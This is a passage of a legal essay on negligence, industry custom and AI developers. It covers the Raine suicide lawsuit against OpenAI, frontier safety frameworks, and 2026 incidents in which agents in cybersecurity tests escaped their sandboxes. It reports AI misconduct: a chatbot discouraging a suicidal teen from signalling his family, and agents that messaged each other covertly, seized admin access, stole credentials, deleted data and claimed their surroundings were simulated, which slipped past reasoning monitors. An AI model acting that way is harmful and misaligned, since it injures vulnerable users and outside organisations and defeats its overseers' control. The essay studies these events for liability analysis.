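OpenAI already had software that flagged messages about self-harm, so the main cost of acting on those flags would have been interrupting people who were in no danger. The Raines say that, according to OpenAI's own documentation, the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Suppose this means that it catches 99.8% of messages about self-harm and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. If 1,000 of every million messages concern self-harm, the tool flags 998 of them correctly. It also flags

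0.002 × 999,000 = 1,998

messages by mistake, so two-thirds of the flags are wrong. That would be a serious objection to closing accounts or calling the police, but a weak one to displaying a crisis number.

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence that a user is at risk than a single flag. At that error rate, a person who sent 300 harmless messages a day would trigger about four false flags a week. The Raines allege that Adam was sending more than 300 a day by April 2025, and that the tool was flagging more than twenty a week. OpenAI could have reserved its stronger responses, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, for users with many flags in a short time. One drawback is that a novelist writing about suicide might trigger them too. The tool could also miss signs of risk. By the Raines' own account, it gave one of the last photographs Adam sent a 0% score for self-harm risk.

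A jury applying the Hand formula would therefore consider several precautions, and it could find OpenAI negligent for omitting a less burdensome one even if the company had good reasons to reject the most drastic.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Insurance Journal reported. It said he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company accused him of violating its terms of use and deliberately working around its safety filters.

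The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took a precaution, but also that its software detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued anyway.

The Raines may have difficulty proving causation. Their complaint quotes Adam's statement that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so OpenAI can argue that he might have died even if ChatGPT had always refused to discuss suicide. The Raines can reply that they allege more than a failure to help. When Adam considered leaving a sign for his family to find, they say, ChatGPT urged him not to. If it had ended the conversation instead, it would at least not have discouraged him.

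The misuse argument resembles Tesla's argument that the driver should have watched the road. It seems weaker here because a company that builds safeguards for suicidal teenagers should expect some of them to try to get around the safeguards.

News reports of OpenAI's answer mention no defence based on industry practice, though the company could still raise one. No court appears to have ruled on industry custom for chatbots in *Garcia* or *Raine*. If *Raine* reached a jury, the judge could give California's standard instruction on custom.

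### Later suits and newer safeguards

Ramakrishnan lists seven more complaints filed against OpenAI in California on November 6, 2025. In one of them, later revised as Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin alleges that the company cut short its safety testing and did not warn that ChatGPT could cause depression and psychosis. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a wrongful death suit from June 2026, brings the same seven types of claim as *Raine*. The Florida Attorney General has also sued OpenAI and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The suits now extend beyond mental health. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who asked ChatGPT about his symptoms hours before a medical emergency.

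Some plaintiffs have added theories that make industry practice less relevant. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe pleaded negligent entrustment in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). That claim normally requires proof that the defendant supplied something dangerous to a person it knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it, so it depends on what the developer knew about a particular user. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly. If a developer promised to alert parents in a crisis and then ran the alert system carelessly, its rivals' lack of such a system would be little excuse.

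Custom may also begin to help plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan writes that several developers now monitor conversations for strong signs of mental distress. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive certain alerts, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines call the controls superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on. A family suing over a death in late 2026 could still cite such measures against a developer that had none, but the Raines would have to show what was common, or at least reasonable, by April 2025.

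### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

A transcript shows what a chatbot did, but not whether its developer was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that in egregious cases the transcript should be enough to get the case to a jury. Under his "malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who proved that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would not need expert testimony or any other evidence of breach. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but would not have to.

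He suggests two ways to define a malfunction:

- The model behaves much as a person might, and its behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it.
- The model violates a clear, concrete expectation of safety that its user or other people hold.

The allegations in *Raine* would probably meet the first definition. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide, and the Raines cite that law in a separate claim. In the warehouse example, an agent that obeyed a stranger's planted instructions and overrode a safety limit would fit the second definition better.

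Courts already let jurors infer carelessness from some accidents, such as the falling barrel mentioned earlier, and many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan proposes extending this inference to AI, mainly because proving breach may be expensive and experts may be hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work at frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models also depend on the developers for access.

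The savings could change what a case is worth. Suppose that a family would receive $10 million if it won. Expert evidence on breach costs $2 million, there is a 25% chance that the judge will find it inadequate, and a jury that hears it will side with the family 60% of the time. The claim is then worth

0.75 × 0.6 × $10 million − $2 million = $2.5 million.

If the family could go to the jury with the transcript alone, its chance of winning there might fall to 50%, but the claim would be worth $5 million. The developer would have to offer more to settle.

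The doctrine would make custom less important because the judge would start by comparing the model's behaviour with a human wrongdoer's, rather than comparing the developer's precautions with those of its rivals. If every company's chatbot sometimes encouraged users to kill themselves, each instance would still be a malfunction. The lack of an expert willing to call the whole industry careless would not spare the developer a trial. The developer could use custom only at trial, to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care despite the malfunction.

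Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it was not negligent.

| Rule | What the plaintiff needs on breach to reach a jury | Who loses if the evidence on breach is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Evidence that the developer should have acted differently | The plaintiff |
| Malfunction doctrine | Proof of the malfunction | The plaintiff |
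| Stronger version | Proof of the malfunction | The developer |

A developer could still win often under the milder version if jurors gave custom as much weight as lay people did in the experiments described earlier. To win under the stronger version, it would need evidence of custom that did more than raise a doubt.

### Whether a malfunction shows carelessness

Ramakrishnan considers the objection that plaintiffs who don't have to prove breach will uncover less about how developers work. He replies that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs will investigate anyway, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages, and cites the allegations in *Raine* of a rushed launch. The reply is convincing for cases that go to trial. But if the doctrine raised the value of claims, developers might settle more of them before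 plaintiffs had obtained any internal documents.

A more serious objection is that a malfunction may be poor evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests either that the developer omitted a precaution that would have detected the risk or that it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But a developer might have used every reasonable test and safeguard and still have a small failure rate, which produces some terrible conversations when there are enough users.

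The more that care reduces malfunctions, the more strongly a malfunction suggests negligence. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each handle a billion conversations, and the careful developer has 100 egregious malfunctions while the careless one has 1,000. Carelessness is then responsible for 900 of the 1,100 malfunctions, or 82%, and a jury could reasonably infer negligence from a malfunction. If the best available precautions would instead have prevented only 200 of the careless developer's 1,000 malfunctions, the careful developer would have 800. Carelessness would then be responsible for 200 of the 1,800 malfunctions, or 11%, and the inference would usually be wrong.

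A court would need experts to identify which of these situations it faced, and they would probably start by comparing developers' failure rates. This would bring back much of the expense that the doctrine is supposed to avoid, along with evidence of industry practice. The comparison could also mislead the jury. If every developer omitted the same useful precaution, their failure rates might be similar, and all of them would look careful.

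The objection is much stronger against the version that makes developers disprove negligence than against the one that only lets a jury hear the case. It is also stronger when a chatbot gives one dreadful answer than when it keeps failing for months. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI's own software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, the company will have difficulty arguing that this was a rare failure no reasonable precaution could have caught.

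## Frontier safety frameworks as a possible industry custom

The Raines built their case mainly on OpenAI's own rules. A plaintiff who wanted to show what the whole industry does would probably begin with frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they test models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023 and hoped such policies would become "voluntary industry standards", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks too. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, so a court would have ample material to examine.

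These documents are weaker evidence of custom than they look. A framework is a company's own account of what it does or plans to do, so the plaintiff would still need internal records and witnesses to show that developers ordinarily follow their policies. The frameworks also cover only the worst dangers. Anthropic states in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the policy covers only catastrophic risks and is not designed to be comprehensive. In the warehouse example, a developer could follow every line of such a policy without ever considering whether a person should confirm dangerous commands.

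### What developers agree on

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies. The policies shared several elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, safeguards on release and conditions for halting work. The companies agree much less about how strict each of these precautions must be.

| Practice | How far developers agree | What a plaintiff could argue |
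|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Widely, but without a shared test | A developer that skipped testing fell below custom |
| Security of model weights | In principle, but not on the level | A better-protected rival shows that more was feasible |
| Outside review | Divided, and often left to the developer | Rivals that allow it show that it is workable |
| A promise to stop whatever rivals do | Missing from the leading frameworks | The whole industry is too lax |

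A plaintiff would have the easiest case against a developer that released a powerful model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, because the developer would struggle to argue that testing is impractical when its competitors all do it.

Most defendants will probably have run some tests, which the plaintiff will say were poor. Custom helps much less in such a case than when a developer ran no tests, because the companies have not agreed on what a good test is. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, and concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company that tested for an afternoon and one that tested for three months could both claim to follow industry practice. The judges in *The T.J. Hooper* had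 a similar problem when one counted tugs with radios and the other counted companies that supplied them.

The frameworks can also show what developers knew about the limits of their tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous. Under the expert-knowledge rule in *Borel*, a competitor that relied on similar tests would have trouble claiming that nobody had thought of this problem.

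Some practices are improving. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal for its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, almost three months early. If a rival has nothing comparable, a plaintiff could use Hand's reasoning that when practice is divided, a court may side with the more careful firm. But the marine radio in Hand's case was a cheap device that any owner could buy, while Anthropic was working on what it had described as a research problem, and it judged its own success. The plaintiff would have to prove that the rival could have built such a system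 in time.

### Model weights and outside review

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquires during training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Every serious framework therefore includes some protection for weights, but the levels of protection are hard to compare. RAND, a research organisation, has described five levels of security, the fourth of which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable state hackers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's levels, while OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed types of controls.

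If hackers stole a model's weights and used the model to attack a hospital, neither side could simply look up the industry's customary level of security to prove whether the developer had met it. They would have to argue about which controls were feasible, what those controls cost and whether they would have stopped these particular hackers. One competitor's better security would be useful evidence of feasibility, but companies publish few details about their security, so the hospital might need a court order to obtain them.

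Outside review is less established. Anthropic writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of review it wants, and calls its own efforts an experiment. It requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the Risk Report omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's record of changes. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company decide whether a release needed outside testing.

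A developer that refuses outside review is therefore not yet departing from a settled custom, but it would struggle to argue that such review is impossible. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff in 2026. Causation would be harder for the plaintiff to prove than feasibility, because she would have to show that a reviewer would probably have found the flaw that injured her and that the developer would have acted on the finding.

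A jury might use Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers to distinguish useful outside reviews from token ones. Under these rules, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation should not depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies. A review by a consultant who depended on the developer's approval would deserve little weight, even if the developer could call it an outside review.

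### A pledge to pause that now depends on rivals

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the required safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. In the July version, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The commitment lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

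Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Other companies had already written similar qualifications. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. In those versions, none of the three companies promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

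Anthropic mainly weakened a promise, although the change looks like a decline in industry custom. GovAI emphasises that the company did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. The old pledge would therefore give a court little evidence of what developers ordinarily do. It showed that one company had thought a pause might be necessary, but not that anyone had tried one and found it workable.

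The change still matters because it shows what would happen if custom were a complete defence. Under the old Pennsylvania rule in *Titus*, a handful of companies could lower the legal standard by editing their policies. Under the modern rule, those edits affect only the evidence, and jurors can ask why the companies made them. As with OpenAI's abandoned rule on self-harm, a good reason would help the defendant. A jury might accept that a pause by one company would achieve nothing, but it should be less sympathetic to a company that dropped a precaution because its competitors were making money without it.

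Critics of the new policy say that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz writes that many people relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In an online discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter argues that the original text was clear and unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change.

A company's broken safety promise may be of limited help to an injured stranger in a negligence claim. Hurwitz and Lu explain that before treating a company's best practices as a legal duty, however ambitious those practices are, courts typically want proof that someone relied on them or that the company's conduct increased the risk. The people who relied on Anthropic's pledge, for example when deciding where to work, are unlikely to be the people whom a stolen model injures.

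A company that ignores its current policy is in a worse position than one that openly changes it. Courts can treat a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence when the departure increases the risk. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations, which would give a plaintiff a list of things to check. But it describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company activated part of its policy in November 2026. That timing could matter after an accident, because a plaintiff would want to know which precautions had become due and whether they were in place.

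Later that month, Anthropic did more than its policy required. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific security incident had prompted the six-week delay in training.

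That conduct would be better evidence than the old pledge for a plaintiff suing a competitor, because it shows that a leading developer could wait while its rivals were close behind. Amodei called the delays costly, and WSOC-TV reports his view that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so a smaller developer could argue that the same delay would hurt it more. The plaintiff would also have to explain what six more weeks would have achieved. If the competitor would have run the same tests and missed the same flaw, the delay would not have prevented the accident.

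### Precautions that Anthropic recommends but won't adopt alone

Anthropic's current policy sets out the company's own plans and a more ambitious list of measures that the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Anthropic says it will promote these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the two lists varies. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide criteria continuously but does not guarantee it. For models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to design new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends controls that would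 stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on use.

In these lists, the company identified specific precautions and explained why the danger called for them, but declined to promise them. Mowshowitz, in the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that if the list describes what would keep people safe, anything less is presumably insufficient "by construction". For a plaintiff's lawyer addressing a jury, the list would be good evidence that the company foresaw the danger and knew of a precaution against it. The policy alone wouldn't prove that the company failed to take the precaution, because it may do more than it promises.

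Even proof of the omission would not establish negligence. The law doesn't require a company to keep risks reliably low at any price, and some precautions achieve less when only one company takes them. Suppose that fourth-level security costs a developer $800 million a year. It reduces the yearly chance that thieves will steal the model and use it in a $30 billion attack from 5% to 1%. The expected harm it prevents seems to be

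0.04 × $30 billion = $1.2 billion.

That is more than the cost, so omitting the precaution would be negligent under the Hand formula. But suppose 60% of the attacks it stopped would happen anyway, because thieves would steal a similar model from a less careful company. The precaution then prevents only $480 million of harm, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. If five such developers all adopted it, thieves would have no easier target, and the industry would spend $4 billion a year to prevent about $6 billion of expected harm.

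This is the best version of Anthropic's argument, and it depends on a fact the two sides could dispute. In the example, omitting the precaution is reasonable only if more than a third of the attacks would happen anyway. The defendant would need evidence about real hackers and competitors, not just a general claim that the industry is in a race. A judge might also refuse to let a careless company excuse itself by pointing to others' carelessness, for the reason given in the discussion of SB 1047.

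The argument is weaker for precautions whose benefits don't depend on what rivals do. An employee who wants to misuse a model at one company can't easily get the same access at another, so controls on insiders would prevent most of the expected harm even if no competitor had them. A developer that recommended such controls to everyone but didn't adopt them itself would need another explanation, such as their cost or the delay to ordinary research.

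Anthropic's policy could also produce evidence about custom that a plaintiff could not assemble alone. If the company concludes that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, but justifies going ahead partly because rivals' systems already pose similar risks, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In a lawsuit, the company might have to hand over a detailed survey of the industry together with an admission that the absolute risk was high. Jurors could take this as proof that the company knew the danger and went ahead, or that it had thought about the decision carefully.

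A company can avoid creating such evidence by recommending only what it already does. That would be bad because regulators and other developers learn from candid recommendations. Courts can limit the problem by letting jurors treat a recommendation as evidence that a danger was foreseeable and a precaution conceivable, while still requiring proof that the precaution was worth taking.

### NIST, the European code and the White House accord

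Standards from outside the companies may be better evidence of reasonable care, because developers don't write them alone. The best known in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. It describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the NIST framework already carries legal weight through negligence law. They focus on one action that NIST suggested in a 2024 supplement on generative AI, which was to make a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many frontier developers did not appear to have such a plan. Citing the tugboat case, they conclude that many of these companies were already breaching a duty of care, unless they had unpublished plans.

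A voluntary standard such as NIST's framework can be evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it does not settle the question. NIST tells organisations to apply the framework as best suits their needs and resources, so a jury could decide that a suggested action, such as planning when to stop because of unacceptable risk, was sensible without deciding that every company had to take it. If a developer had no such plan, the plaintiff would still have to show that a reasonable one would have led it to stop in time. A developer could also satisfy the suggestion on paper with a plan that sets the level of unacceptable risk so high that it never has to stop.

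The framework would probably help defendants more often than it hurt them, because it mostly concerns process. A company can document that it identified risks, assigned responsibility for them and reviewed its decisions. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such evidence may persuade a jury that a company took safety seriously, but Hurwitz and Lu write that following NIST or ISO standards "may suggest prudence but will not guarantee immunity". Standards for AI are also based on little experience.

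It also matters whether the standard addresses the kind of accident that occurred. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a chatbot company that has a certified governance process but no procedure for users at risk of self-harm. The certificate would be little evidence that the company had taken care to protect those users.

European rules use "state of the art" in a more demanding sense. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to having a state-of-the-art framework. The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice developers already accept, so a signatory can't meet the standard just by matching its competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

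The code also commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This seems hard to reconcile with frameworks in which stopping depends on what rivals do, and a plaintiff could point to the apparent conflict. The developer might reply that the code lets it choose its own criteria for acceptable risk and that it had taken rivals' models into account.

In an American court, signing the code would be evidence that the company considered its commitments feasible, but it would not make them the standard of care. Under the EU's AI Act, developers that follow certain formal European standards are presumed to comply with the Act. But Hurwitz and Lu point out that this presumption is not itself a rule of tort law, so its effect on a claim for damages would depend on each country's law.

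The White House accord of September 2026 is newer and weaker evidence of custom. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, but a jury could still hear that the leading companies had agreed an outside auditor was appropriate. If most of them then hired one, a company without one would be departing from custom. Until they do, the accord is evidence only of what they promised, not of their ordinary practice, and it would be nearly useless in a case about a model released in 2025.

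A company could cite the accord in its own defence, but a plaintiff could argue convincingly that the accord does not go far enough. According to Scripps News, two months after signing it, Amodei, who heads one of the signatories, called for stronger risk assessments that cover models used inside the companies, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. If he thinks the industry needs more than the accord provides, jurors have little reason to treat compliance with it as proof of reasonable care.

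### Whether compliance should be a defence

Some defenders of the industry want legislatures to change the rule that compliance is only evidence. Under one proposal, companies or a standards body would establish best practices for security and reducing risk, and developers that followed them would have an effective safe harbour from liability. A developer could also sell its product without following the practices and rely on insurance if something went wrong. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would similarly have shielded developers that complied with voluntary third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

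Supporters of a safe harbour share Justice Mitchell's worry in *Titus* that jurors would dictate how a business is run. They argue that developers who could rely on a published list would know what the law expected and have a clear reason to adopt everything on it. They add that American tort law has historically expanded liability, so they are not very reassured by a promise that juries will be moderate. Citing empirical research, they also doubt that the threat of lawsuits does much to make companies guard against rare disasters.

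The main objection is that a safe harbour favours the industry more than ordinary negligence law does. Developers can already tell a jury that they followed the best available standard, and the jury may well agree. The safe harbour changes the outcome only when jurors would have found the standard inadequate, so its whole effect is to make injured people lose cases they would otherwise have won. The people who write the standard would have a financial interest in keeping it cheap to meet. Without public oversight or the threat of liability, nothing would stop it from becoming a formality.

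As Judge Posner's distinction suggests, this objection is strongest when the victim is a stranger rather than a customer who could have negotiated over who pays for an accident. If a fire damages the building next door and the developer doesn't pay, the neighbour has to, even if the result is called a compromise and the developer could have prevented the fire much more easily.

A fixed standard may also stop safety practices from improving. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a liability shield limited to companies that meet certain standards would weaken their incentive to do more. In the warehouse example, a standard written before researchers discovered the planted-instruction attack would not mention confirmation of dangerous commands. A developer could learn of the attack, leave out the confirmation step and keep its protection until the standard was updated. The ordinary rule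 would let a jury consider what the developer had learned.

Supporters can answer some of these objections by changing who writes the standard. An independent body under government supervision would have less reason to keep the standard cheap to meet, and it could update it quickly. It would still have to find experts who don't depend on the companies, which van der Merwe and colleagues think could be difficult because the field's leading researchers have close ties to the developers. AI Frontiers also notes a shortage of qualified auditors and a risk of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

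A weaker protection would keep most of the benefit. A law modelled on the state presumptions for products mentioned earlier could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it fully followed an independent standard, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The plaintiff could do so by showing that the developer knew of a danger the standard didn't address, much as Behymer's lawyers showed that the railroad's crew knew about the ice.

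## The agent intrusions of 2026 and the case against a whole industry

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that, during cybersecurity tests, their models had entered the computer systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. Because four leading developers had similar accidents within months of each other, a plaintiff could argue that the whole frontier industry had been careless.

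### What happened at the four companies

Developers run these tests to learn how well a model can hack before they decide how to release it. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability. They then rely on a sealed test environment to keep its attacks away from real targets.

OpenAI had the largest incident. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in such a test reached the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, took credentials, and copied private code and data. They also misused accounts and an application belonging to customers of other services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents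 that had found an unauthorised way to communicate, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

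That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three intrusions, the earliest from April. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth, from January. In one incident, the model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic first contacted the victims in late July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

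Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited an unnamed person who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026).

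The stated causes of the incidents differ. Reuters attributed those at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left the tests connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unreported flaw in supporting software. Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI might argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Even experts seem to have been surprised. One of the people who investigated the attack with METR wrote a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

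But OpenAI had several warnings, all of which appear in its own report:

- On May 13, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed credential to look for a missing file on Hugging Face.
- Around May 26, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and to the agents' messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
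- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service that many tests shared.

OpenAI took that service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says its incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. That is a weak excuse in court because the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge.

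A defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. OpenAI had restricted its tests' internet access because it worried about unauthorised network activity. After July 5 it also knew that agents had defeated the restrictions on a particular service. Its position is therefore closer to that of the railroad in *Behymer*, whose crew knew about the ice, than to that of the water company in *Blyth*, which had no experience of such a severe frost.

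OpenAI has a better argument about its response, which is that it fixed the flaw it knew about and could not have known about the next one. Jurors would have to decide whether the company should have expected another unknown flaw after the agents had already found one, and whether two days was long enough to check.

### What Anthropic could have foreseen

The danger in Anthropic's tests was easier to see. The company had instructed its models to break into a target without telling them which systems were off limits. If the test environment had a working internet connection, the models could obviously end up attacking a real system. The harder factual question is whether Anthropic had any reason to doubt that the environment was cut off from the internet.

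In a letter to Dario Amodei on September 2, Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before Anthropic began its review on July 23. He complained that Anthropic had not fully answered an earlier question about whether anyone had warned it. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask the same questions and could demand the relevant documents, though the letter itself is not an official finding.

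Casar also observed that the April intrusion had gone undetected for about three months. The January intrusion went undetected until August, when Anthropic found it. Developers may find it increasingly hard to claim that such incidents surprise them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

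### A negligence analysis of the missing precautions

The companies' reports contain enough facts to test some of the precautions a plaintiff might name, though no report settles whether a developer took reasonable care.

| Untaken precaution | Available and affordable beforehand? | Did anyone use it? | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: keep the tests stopped after July 5 | Yes, at the cost of a delay | OpenAI did so after July 20 | Probably, if staff had looked beyond the known flaw |
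| OpenAI: monitor agents closely during tests | Yes, it already monitored coding agents | OpenAI and Anthropic, in part | Only if staff had acted on the alerts |
| OpenAI: remove impossible tasks | Partly, since they are hard to identify | The reports don't say | It would have reduced the risk |
| Anthropic and Meta: confirm that the test is offline | Yes, cheaply | The reports don't say | Almost certainly |
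| Anthropic: state which systems are off limits | Yes, in a few sentences | Not in these tests | Possibly, depending on the model |
| Anthropic: review test records promptly | Yes | Anthropic reviewed samples | Not the first intrusion, but perhaps the later ones |

If, to use invented figures, a longer pause at OpenAI would have cost $3 million, and restarting the tests created a 10% chance of an intrusion that would cost outsiders $50 million, the expected harm was $5 million. Under the Hand formula, the pause was then worth its cost if it would have removed more than 60% of the risk. Staff might have removed most of the risk by reading the agents' messages and looking for other ways out, but very little by only rechecking the flaw they had just fixed. The plaintiff would need an expert to explain what a competent investigation would have found.

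The delay itself may have been a fairly small burden. The main model in the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customers were waiting for it. But the company was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers use the results of these tests to design safeguards.

Monitoring looks like a strong candidate because OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had received an alert in June and let the test continue. The company has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule might have helped more in July than the current monitoring system would have.

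When Anthropic later tested several monitors against records of its incidents, those that watch a model live and block its actions reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that examined the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident with the harmful software, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. A plaintiff should therefore propose live monitoring. It would have had plenty of time to work, since each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity.

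Both developers could fairly object to keeping their ordinary safeguards on during tests. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so a test with those safeguards on would provide little evidence of what the model can do without them. This objection doesn't apply to a monitor that ends a test only when the model leaves the permitted area.

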